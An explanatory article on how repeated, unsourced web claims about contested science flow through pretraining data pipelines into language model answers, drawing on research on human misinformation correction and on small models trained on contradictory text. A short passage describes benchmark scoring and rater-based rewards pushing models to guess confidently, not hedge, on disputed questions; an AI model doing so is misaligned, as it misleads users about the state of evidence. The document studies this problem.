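# How confident, unsourced claims on the web shape what language models say about contested science

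## What the question is and how web text reaches a model's answers

Large language models are computer programs that write text and answer questions. They learn to do this from very large collections of text, most of it from the public web. Much of that text concerns science, including encyclopedia articles, research papers, and comment threads where people make firm claims without giving a source. These claims may be true or false, and other users sometimes correct them later. The question is how the claims and corrections affect a model's answers, especially on scientific matters that are still in dispute.

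In a fictional forum thread, someone asks whether magnesium tablets help healthy adults sleep. Suppose that existing trials have conflicting results and sleep researchers disagree. The first commenter says confidently that a big trial showed years ago that magnesium works, but doesn't name the trial. Three other users repeat the claim in their own words. A fifth then objects that nobody can find this trial and that the published ones have conflicting results.

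### From the forum to the training data

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that it holds over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. The archive leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, so the magnesium thread is included only if people can read the forum without logging in.

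Many companies don't disclose what they do next. The Allen Institute for AI described its steps in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Software extracted the text from each page, and simple rules then removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, pages full of symbols, repetitive pages and pages outside set length limits. None of these rules checked whether a statement was true. About 15% of the documents remained. The length limits accounted for nearly half of the removals and could easily exclude a thread of five short comments.

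Removing duplicates matters more for the example, because repetition puts the claim in the majority. *Olmo 3* describes three passes. Deleting exact copies reduced the collection from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. The third pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 words). Exact matching alone reduced *CuraWeb* (2026), another web collection, from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion documents. If a second site republishes the whole thread, steps like these will probably delete the copy. They leave the three repetitions inside the thread, since each user phrased the claim differently, and even a pasted sentence would be far shorter than 500 bytes. Deduplication matches strings of characters, so it doesn't reduce how often a claim appears when many people make it in different words.

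The near-copy pass can also affect the correction. It compares pages by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short word sequences that two pages share divided by the number that occur in either. If the similarity is above 0.80, the pass keeps only the most recently crawled version. Suppose the crawler visited the thread once before the correction and once after it. If the five comments are equally long and share no phrases, the two versions have a similarity of exactly 0.80. If the correction is slightly shorter than the other comments, the similarity is above 0.80 and the pass removes the old version. If it is slightly longer, the pass keeps both. Unless the search for repeated passages catches the overlap, the training data then contain the claim eight times and the correction once.

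Developers often score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small model that learns from examples what good text looks like. For Olmo 3, the good examples were chatbot conversations, instructions, and ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from Reddit. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reproduces the data card of a similar dataset, drawn from the forums explainlikeimfive, askscience and AskHistorians. That dataset stores each answer with its number of upvotes and replaces every link with a generic token. A classifier can learn the style of a clear, popular explanation from such examples, but not whether the explanation is right.

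The amount of forum text in a model's training data depends partly on the filter used to select web pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by format. Comment sections, which included discussion forums, made up 8.3% of it. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favours educational pages, cut this share to 4.4%. DCLM-fasttext, a filter whose recipe the Olmo 3 developers largely followed, raised it to 12.4%. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) likewise found that DCLM's filter favours question-and-answer sites such as reddit.com, stackexchange.com and physicsforums.com. The Olmo 3 developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within each topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The magnesium thread might therefore be absent from one model's training data and occur seven times in another's.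 The same general recipe is still in use, as *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes crawling, rule-based filtering, deduplication and model-based filtering of web pages up to October 2025.

Olmo 3 also took in forum text after pretraining, when its developers continued training it on 100 billion selected tokens. They picked out academically relevant Reddit forums and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of posts and comments as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of those tokens. In a trial run, this material raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by three points. But this kind of rewriting could turn the first magnesium comment into a quiz question with "magnesium works" marked as the right answer, and it might leave out the correction, which is in a separate comment.

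### What prediction does with four claims and one correction

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual token.

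Now reduce the thread to one choice. The text so far is "Did a trial settle it?", and the next token is "yes" in four comments and "no" in one. A learner that gives "yes" the probability *q* has a total penalty of

L(*q*) = −4 ln *q* − ln(1 − *q*).

The penalty is smallest when 4/*q* = 1/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 4/5. It is about 2.50 there, compared with 3.47 for an undecided learner (*q* = 0.5) and 4.65 for a nearly certain one (*q* = 0.99). So a learner that only copied frequencies would give the claim a probability of 4 in 5.

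That figure measures how often the claim is repeated, not how well it is supported. Three of the four comments merely follow the first, so a careful reader would count one claim against one objection. Making that adjustment lowers the model's penalty only if it also helps the model predict other text.

Real models do more than copy the frequencies in one thread. They learn from trillions of tokens, including trial reports and reviews of the same question. Their predictions also depend on context, so a question in the style of a medical journal can produce a different continuation from one in the style of a forum. Frequency still influences those predictions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats the frequencies in the training data as a prior, or starting probability, and analyses cases in which the more common association competes with the one that the evidence in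 the prompt favours. The 4 in 5 is best treated as a baseline that a real model may exceed or fall below.

Models can also give false answers when their training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed mathematically that a model that fits the distribution of such text well should still make certain errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they expect the rate of wrong answers after pretraining to be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This makes it harder to trace a false answer back to a forum. If a model cites a non-existent magnesium trial, it may have picked it up from the thread or made it up, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

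### Later training and web search

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training shifts the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. In automated variants, software or another model does the rating. Truthfulness can be among the qualities rewarded. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that the reward may track only what the human rater believes to be true. A rater who has read the same forums might well approve of the magnesium claim.

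Scoring rules can also turn a model's leaning into a flat statement. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 if it answers "yes" and 0 if it abstains. Even at a probability of 0.3, answering would score better than abstaining. Developers who optimise for such scores therefore encourage guessing, including on disputed questions, where an honest answer needs a hedge.

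The training text discussed so far affects a model by changing its weights. Answer-time text enters through the prompt instead. When a chatbot searches the web while answering, the search tool may place the magnesium thread beside the user's question. This doesn't change the weights, and the thread has no further effect once it is out of the prompt. If a moderator deletes the first comment today, a search tomorrow may return different text, but a model trained on last year's copy keeps whatever it learned until developers retrain it.

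*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) shows how much the prompt can change a model's answers while its weights stay the same. GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, answered 67% of a set of science questions correctly unaided, 84% with a supporting passage in the prompt, and 57% when the passage contained false counterparts of the supporting sentences. Its stated confidence fell only from 0.85 unaided to 0.83 with the false sentences.

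### Fabricated, settled and contested

A wrong statement about science can be wrong in different ways, and a good answer looks different in each case.

A fabricated claim is one that someone made up, such as a claim about a trial that never took place. A model asked about that trial should answer that it knows of no such trial. Other claims are false answers to settled questions. If a user writes that antibiotics cure the common cold, the model should say that they don't, since informed experts agree on this. When informed experts disagree, the question is contested, and the model should describe the disagreement and how strong the evidence is on each side. For example, magnesium may well help people sleep. If it does, the first comment in the thread was right about the effect and wrong only in calling the matter settled. A model that denied any effect would also be wrong to treat the matter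 as settled.

The thread mixes these cases. The trial it mentions may be made up or a distorted memory of some small study, while the question the trial addresses is contested.

The difference matters for research because each kind of claim is surrounded by different text. Experimenters like fabricated claims because no other document mentions them, so any trace in the answers must come from the experiment. But this also means the model has little text that contradicts them. A large body of correct text contradicts a false claim about a settled question, while a contested question has respectable text on both sides. A result for one of these cases may therefore not hold for the others. Contested questions are also the hardest to score, because answers can only be compared with a distribution of expert opinion rather than a known correct answer.

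### What it means for a model to believe something

Saying that a model "believes" the magnesium claim is shorthand for saying that it answers as if the claim were true, across different wordings and in related tasks. Researchers can measure this tendency, but a single "yes" is weak evidence of it.

The simplest measurement is to ask directly, preferably many times, and to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers can also look at the probabilities behind the reply. Hofweber and colleagues propose putting the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and computing

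credence(*p*) = A / (A + D),

where A is the total probability of replies that assent ("yes", "indeed") and D that of replies that dissent. If a model gives 0.48 to assent, 0.12 to dissent and the remaining 0.40 to evasions, its credence is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8. The method fails, as they point out, for a model that can lie. Nor does a high credence make a model right, and whether confidence matches accuracy is a separate matter, known as calibration.

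Other tests look for consistency. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, checked whether models gave the same answer to paraphrases, and whether a model that accepted "a viper is a vertebrate" also accepted "a viper has a brain". Their models were small, with about 100 million weights, and scored under 70% on paraphrases. Much more capable models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of which was forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief in each case, then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put the remaining answers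 in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models much less often. The prompts described the cases, so the test shows that a model's answers can be consistent, but not that a claim from the web would affect them as consistently.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a belief's strength by how easily the belief can be decoded from the model's internal representations, averaged over layers and positions in the text. Researchers can then compare two rival beliefs while the model generates an answer. However, according to the paper, such a representation may guide the next steps of the text without systematically affecting the final decision.

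Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called "belief". Hofweber and colleagues set out an argument against the term. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model that has only been through pretraining are defective only if they predict text badly, and the text itself is full of contradictions. They think later training for truthfulness can change this. Hase and colleagues defend the term by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that someone who calls a raccoon's inner state a "registration" or a "data-structure" will still predict the animal's behaviour by the ordinary logic of belief. The dispute matters little for the magnesium claim. Calling the model's state a belief is useful to the extent that it helps us predict the model's next answer, and the results of Smolin and Wilder suggest that it often does for capable models. Researchers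 also study how far an acquired claim spreads into related answers, which is sometimes called belief depth. They mainly use synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains a model on many machine-written documents that take a chosen claim to be true.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on how the magnesium thread would affect a model comes from several kinds of research, none of which fully answers the question.

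| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it could show about the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology experiments | Give people false information, correct it, then test their reasoning | Whether a remembered correction undoes a claim in human readers; models may differ |
| Models trained from scratch | Control all of the text, including how often claims contradict each other | How the ratio of claims to corrections affects answers, though usually in small models |
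| Further training of existing models | Add documents that assert or correct a chosen claim | How much text it takes to change a capable model's answers; the dose may be far from that on the real web |
| Data attribution | Estimate how much particular training documents contributed to an output | Whether forum pages contribute to real answers; the estimates are approximate |
| Prompt experiments | Put claims and corrections in front of the model as it answers | The effect of a thread that a search retrieves, but not of one in the training data |
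| Field cases | Follow a known false claim from the web into the answers of public chatbots | That the whole route can work in practice, often without showing which step was responsible |
| Tests of confidence | Compare a model's certainty with its accuracy or with expert opinion | Whether models overstate contested findings, but not where the overstatement came from |

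## Experiments on people whose false beliefs survive correction

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised the standard experiment on how correcting a false claim affects people's reasoning in 1988. Johnson and Seifert's 1994 version, about a warehouse fire, became the classic one. People in these experiments often keep reasoning from a false cause even though they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

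### The warehouse fire

Connor Desai (2018), in *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, describes a procedure in which participants read a series of short messages, as if following breaking news. The first five give general information about a warehouse fire. The sixth mentions oil paint and gas cylinders in the warehouse, which suggests that careless storage caused the fire. The thirteenth corrects the sixth, stating that no paint or cylinders had been there. A second group reads about the paint and cylinders but gets no correction, and in many experiments a third group never reads about them.

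Participants then answer written questions. Some are about facts, such as the cost of the damage, and others require an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The experimenters count an answer like "exploding gas cylinders" as a reference to the false cause, but not "electrical short circuit". Another question tests whether the participant remembers the correction.

In an invented example, participants refer to the false cause five times on average without a correction, three times with one, and once if they never read the claim. The correction effect is the drop from five references to three, and the persistence effect is the remaining difference between three and one.

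Johnson and Seifert found that the correction had no effect, even though it came from a police officer investigating the fire, as Ecker and Antonio (2021) note in *Can you believe it?* Later experiments usually found a partial effect, but its size depends heavily on the story. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, used the fire story and a new story with the same structure about a van crash. After a plain correction, 65% of participants acknowledged the correction to the fire story and still referred to the false cause at least once, compared with 22% for the van crash. Much of the older evidence comes from the fire story, so it may overstate how persistent false beliefs generally are.

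### How much of a false belief remains

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not quite remove the effect of the false claim. The remaining effect was a correlation of −.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and was barely statistically significant.

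Corrections seemed much less effective for scientific claims in Chan and Albarracín's (2023) *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, but that paper averaged correction effects with persistence effects and counted the latter as negative. In the invented example above, this would mean averaging +2 and −2 and concluding that the correction did nothing. The paper reported that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were on average unsuccessful, with an estimated effect of 0.19 standard deviations, later revised to 0.11. Neither figure differed reliably from zero.

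Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, calculated the two effects separately from the same data and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also objected to combining them. In a published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the combined measure, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. But they put the correction effect alone at 0.39 and said they had never suggested that corrections don't work. Both sides therefore accept that correcting a scientific claim helps, though how much is less certain. Simmons warns against citing even the separate averages, because the studies differ so much.

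Invented stories may also make correction look easier than it is. In *How to Unring the Bell*, Walter and Murphy found that real-world misinformation is harder to correct than misinformation invented for an experiment.

The closest human test of something like the magnesium thread is *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some of them false. Some participants also saw short user comments debunking most of the false posts. These comments lowered the perceived accuracy of the posts by 0.01 to 0.08 points on a four-point scale, or by 0.07 to 0.16 points when they linked to a fact check. The effect was statistically significant only for comments with links in India. The British participants hardly believed the posts to begin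 with, which left little to correct. Even so, a lone objection under a post seems to reduce belief much less than the corrections in most laboratory experiments.

### A gap in the story or a failure to retrieve the correction

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event that links causes to outcomes. Removing the paint and cylinders from that model leaves the fire without a cause. According to this account, people prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct one with a gap, so they don't fully update the one they have.

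The best-known evidence comes from experiments that give people another explanation to replace the false one. Johnson and Seifert told some participants that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags and empty steel drums, which pointed to arson. Connor Desai reports that in most later studies, such an alternative roughly halved references to the false cause compared with a correction alone. The support from brain scans is weaker. In a 2017 experiment by Gordon and colleagues, people who heard a retraction showed less activity in regions linked to combining information into a story. This difference appeared while they listened, but there was little sign of it when they later recalled the material.

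The other explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction but retrieve only the claim. Recognising a familiar claim is fast and automatic, while remembering that it was wrong takes effort. If so, corrections should work less well when memory is poor. In a 2017 study by Swire and colleagues that Connor Desai describes, older people were more likely to accept corrected myths, and so were people tested after a longer delay. Warning people beforehand also helps, perhaps because it prompts them to check their memory. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a specific warning about the effect reduced but did not remove it.

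Forgetting the correction cannot fully explain why false beliefs survive it. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) gave participants mock social media posts that accused fictional politicians and then refuted the accusations. Participants rated these politicians lower than those who had never been accused, both immediately and two days later. The difference remained when the analysis included only cases where participants correctly recognised which posts they had seen, including the refutation.

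Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the two accounts more directly in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and later read a retraction. The claim and the retraction each came from either a journalist or a blogger. Some participants learned the source of each statement before reading it, and others only afterwards. The source's credibility affected final judgements only when participants knew the source beforehand. If credibility worked by helping people retrieve one statement or the other, learning the source late should also have had an effect, because participants still learned it before the final questions. The result favours the mental-model account, at least for credibility. The study also found that people's interpretation of the story just after the retraction predicted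 how much they later relied on the claim. This is weaker evidence, because both sets of questions measured agreement with the same claim.

Participants may have some good reasons to keep relying on a corrected claim. Connor Desai points out that the fire story often mentions explosions, toxic fumes and oily smoke, all of which fit burning paint. Participants may also assume that an experimenter who asks about the cause wants the only one the story gave. When Connor Desai and Reimers made the other details more neutral, the effect in the fire story remained large. Ecker and Antonio found that people relied more on the false claim when they disbelieved the correction, but that the effect remained substantial even with corrections that participants rated as highly credible. This is evidence against the suggestion that the effect occurs only in people who don't believe the correction.

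### Repetition makes a claim feel truer

Seeing a claim again can make people find it more credible, even without evidence. This is called the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and repeated some of them two and four weeks later. *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts that participants rated the repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not they were true.

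In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After adjusting for signs of publication bias, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations. The usual explanation, fluency, is that people process a repeated statement more easily and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links between the concepts in a statement. On this second account, the wording can vary if the meaning stays the same, as when three users repeat the magnesium claim in their own words.

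Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. Repetition also affects people whose prior beliefs conflict with the claims. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed a set of claims to people who accepted climate science and tested them 15 minutes later. One earlier exposure raised the perceived truth of climate-sceptical claims by about half a point on a six-point scale, though participants still rated claims in line with climate science as truer overall.

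These findings led to a worry that a correction might do harm by repeating the myth it corrects. The evidence mostly contradicts this. Studies have failed to replicate this "familiarity backfire" effect, according to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*. In a 2017 experiment by Ecker and colleagues, corrections that explicitly restated the false claim reduced reliance on it the most. But a correction can evidently introduce people to the idea it denies. Connor Desai found that participants referred to the false cause even if they had read about it only in the correction, although a reference in an answer is weaker evidence of belief than a direct statement of it.

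### What makes a correction work better

Giving people an alternative explanation is the best-supported way to reduce their reliance on a false claim. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared corrections that named the false claim with vaguer ones, and scored how much participants used the claim in their answers. Both kinds of correction lowered the score by about 2.5 points when they included an alternative cause. Without one, the specific correction lowered it by 1.9 points and the vague one had no effect. This method is hard to apply to contested questions, such as those about magnesium, because an honest correction has no settled answer to offer in place of the claim.

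Evidence on whether the source of a correction matters is less consistent. Ecker and Antonio varied the trustworthiness and expertise of the person issuing the correction. Only trustworthiness made a difference, and corrections from untrustworthy sources had no effect. By contrast, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that both expertise and integrity increased belief in corrections of scientific claims. Expertise may matter more when the claim is technical. The studies also differed in what they measured, which was mainly reasoning in the first and stated belief in the second.

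Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if the claim came from a credible source, if people had seen it several times, or if the correction came late. Corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim. A claim without a source is not necessarily less convincing. In the waterworks experiment, Hey and colleagues found that participants who did not yet know the source agreed with the claim about as much as those who knew it came from a journalist.

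Explaining where an error came from seems to add little to a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers told some participants that the false cause was a lie and others that it was an honest mistake. They found no evidence that either explanation worked better than a correction alone.

The label on a correction affects how well it works. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that people believed a false scientific claim less when the correction was called a "fact-check" than when it was called a "scientific disagreement". Similarly, Ye and colleagues cite work in which the label "false" eliminated the illusory truth effect, while "disputed", which is the accurate label for a contested question, had little impact.

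### Which parts could apply to a language model

Repetition has the clearest counterpart in language models, because it influences their predictions too. People apparently believe repeated claims more because they mistake ease of processing for truth, but a model can favour such claims simply because that helps it predict text, without anything like a feeling of fluency.

The gap that a correction leaves in a person's story has at most a partial counterpart in language models. A text that names arson gives the model another way to complete "The fire was caused by", while a text that only denies that paint caused the fire does not. Alternative explanations might therefore help models as well as people, but this would not show that models prefer a complete story.

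If a model learns the claim from one page in training and the correction from another, a question may elicit only the claim, much as a person may fail to retrieve the correction. If a web search puts the whole thread into the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall either one, so the human findings about delay and ageing don't carry over. Participants also normally read the claim before the correction, while developers usually shuffle their training documents, so a model may be trained on the correction first.

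Explanations of why people keep false beliefs after a correction include discomfort with an unexplained event, suspicion of a cover-up and guesses about what the experimenter wants. A model trained on human writing can imitate people who have such motives, but its answers alone don't show that it has them. A model could also give more weight to a credible source in its prompt without judging whether the source is honest.

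To show continued influence in a model, researchers would need to make the same comparisons as in the warehouse experiment, training one copy of the model on the claim alone, one on the claim and the correction, and one on neither. They would also have to check that the corrected copy can report the correction. If it can't, it may never have learned the correction. A model trained on documents marked as false might still repeat their claims for the same reason.

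## Models trained from scratch on contradictory text

Nobody can list all the text about magnesium that a commercial model was trained on. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on text they wrote themselves, so they know exactly how often each answer occurs. If the text gives a true and a false answer to the same questions equally often, and the model still gives the true one more often, frequency can't be the reason.

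In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on contradictory mathematics. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, both unlabeled. The main models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards.

### Random and coherent errors

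Krestnikov made separate corpora with different kinds of wrong solution. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random corpus, a step goes wrong unpredictably, so the solution might end in 2x + 11, and the error in the next problem would be unrelated.

In the coherent corpus, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all follow the same false rule. For brackets the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which multiplies only the first term, so the answer to the problem above becomes 2x + 5. These errors are as regular as the correct solutions, so someone who learned algebra from this corpus alone would find two complete systems, each used half the time.

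Forums produce both random and coherent errors. If ten users misremember a magnesium trial in ten different ways, their errors are nearly random, but if they all falsely say that a big trial settled the matter, the error is coherent.

### Counting every possible false answer

Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong solution from the corpus. It is the obvious measure, and Krestnikov's first version relied on it, but it is misleading when an error can take several forms.

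Suppose that half of the solutions to some type of problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among four false forms. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false form 0.125. The correct answer is then more probable in every pairwise comparison only because the errors are divided among four forms, even though the model has no preference for truth.

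Krestnikov's revised measure counts all the false forms together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)),

where the sum runs over every false answer that the error generator could have produced. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 0.5. A model that copies frequencies therefore scores 50% however many forms the errors take, and only a score above 50% indicates a preference for the correct answer.

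### What the models preferred

The largest of the main models gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% against random errors. Their pair accuracy was 87.4%, so that older measure made their advantage over chance look about four times as large. The share was 59.4% with a second corpus, in which each problem appears only once.

The smaller models are harder to interpret. Their shares on the main corpus were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%, but these probably don't show a preference for errors. A model that can't yet do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers, all of which are counted in the share. When Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, the largest scored 99.7% on this measure and the smallest 64.1%. On the second corpus, the preference for correct solutions already appeared at 12 million parameters.

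Models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution when the errors were coherent. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and models usually give shorter text a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

The model's preference then depends on frequency. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer on 72% of problems. At 80%, the same proportion as false claims in the magnesium thread, it did so on 90%. Random errors had much less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would be right 20% of the time, while the 86-million-parameter models were right 36% of the time.

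Splitting errors among different wrong answers also affects what users see, even though the effect isn't a preference for truth. A model that always gives its most probable answer will be right if the errors are divided among enough wrong answers. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 53% of problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 36%.

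Krestnikov also tried real text, replacing the names, places and dates in Wikipedia paragraphs. With coherent replacement, which always swapped an item for the same wrong one, the models preferred the original paragraph 46 to 49% of the time, so they did not filter out the consistent falsehood here either. With random replacement they preferred the original about 70% of the time, but this figure can't be interpreted because a typical paragraph had eight replaceable items. That allows so many false versions that a model copying frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every comparison. Counting all the false versions is impossible for most paragraphs. Paragraphs with one replaceable item still had about 2,800, and even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct version a share of at most 6%.

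### Two experiments that lost their meaning

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. A model with limited capacity does better if it can compress its training text. It can store the correct rules of algebra once and use them everywhere, but has to memorise random errors one at a time. Compression would therefore favour the truth over random errors, but not over an equally simple false rule. The explanation also predicts that the model should prefer the truth more strongly as the false system gets more complicated.

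To test this, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with several, assigned to problems at random. Pair accuracy rose from 79% with two rules to 90% with ten, as the theory predicted, but the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 48% with one rule to 39% with ten. With more rules, the model split probability among more false forms, so the correct answer won more comparisons despite its smaller share.

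The other experiment used a rule that depends on a list of stored numbers, and lengthened the list from 1 number to 64. In the largest models, the correct answer's share against the one false answer used in the corpus rose from 56% to 72%. Its share against all possible false answers fell slightly, from 56% to 51%. The models had failed to learn the longer lists, so they couldn't predict which false answer the corpus would give.

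Krestnikov now treats both experiments as negative results and compression as a motivation rather than a measured cause. The second experiment also produced an exception. With a list of one number, the errors are coherent, yet the correct answer had a share above 50% at every model size. Some coherent errors may therefore be easier to filter out than others, but nobody yet knows why.

### False answers that the model can predict

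A later experiment separates the complexity of the errors from how well the model can predict them. The problems are multiplications, and each false answer is the correct one plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In one version, the last digit of one factor decides which number to add. If the number for 7 is 3, then 17 × 4 comes out as 71 instead of 68, and every false answer to a problem with a 7 in that position is 3 too high. A model can learn this rule. In other versions, the choice of error depends on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or on a calculation that the models never learned.

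| How the corpus picks the false answer | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From a calculation the models never learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No false answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

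Except for the one-rule row, all the rows count roughly the same set of false answers, about 17 per problem, so splitting can't explain why their results differ. The correct answer did well when the model couldn't predict the error and badly when it could. The result also holds for models more than thirty times larger than the original ones.

These models still gave more probability to the correct answer than to the predictable error. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65% of the probability when compared with that error alone. Based on these figures, roughly 43% of the total went to the correct answer, a quarter to the error that the rule picks, and a third to errors that the rule would never pick for that problem. The correct answer's share may have fallen because the model became less certain of it, but Krestnikov's saved results can't distinguish this from a shift towards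 the false system.

### Learning which authors to believe

Web text is full of clues about its authors, which the algebra corpora lack. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models use such clues to tell truth from falsehood. According to its persona hypothesis, authors who tend to be right share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model can predict their text better by grouping them together. The model then represents a truthful kind of author, or persona, and an untruthful kind, and answers in line with whichever fits the context.

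The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on similar but unrelated questions. Its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions did not cause the gain. But "no" is often the right answer in this set of questions, as the researchers note, and the model could simply have learned to say it. On a different set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

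Their more controlled test used small models trained from scratch on sums by several invented authors. Each sum began with its author's name. Every operator, such as a plus sign, had a true and a false meaning, and the authors differed in how often they used the true one. In one corpus, some authors were truthful about all four operators and others about none. In the other, each author was truthful about only some operators, so there was no generally truthful group.

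The researchers then added an author who was truthful about three operators and never used the fourth in the training text. After training on the first corpus, the model predicted that this author would be truthful about the fourth operator too. After training on the second, it predicted the opposite, because the most similar author in that corpus was wrong about that operator. So the models could extend an author's reliability to a new topic, but only if reliability was correlated across topics in the training text.

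The models also seemed to compute both answers before giving one. Simple classifiers applied to the internal state just before the answer recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author was named. If large models work the same way, a model that repeats a false claim may still have the correct answer in its internal state.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the authors altogether. Each of their training texts contained two facts, either both correct or both replaced at random. A model that notices an error in the first fact can predict the second better, because it knows not to expect the correct answer. The possible saving is

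H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per text, where ρ is the proportion of correct texts. This comes to 1 bit if half the texts are correct and only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Small models learned the distinction even at 99%. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but their internal states began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500.

In this experiment, "true" means only the answer that appears most often for a given subject. If a false claim about magnesium appeared more often in the training text than the correct one, the same mechanism would presumably mark the false claim as true.

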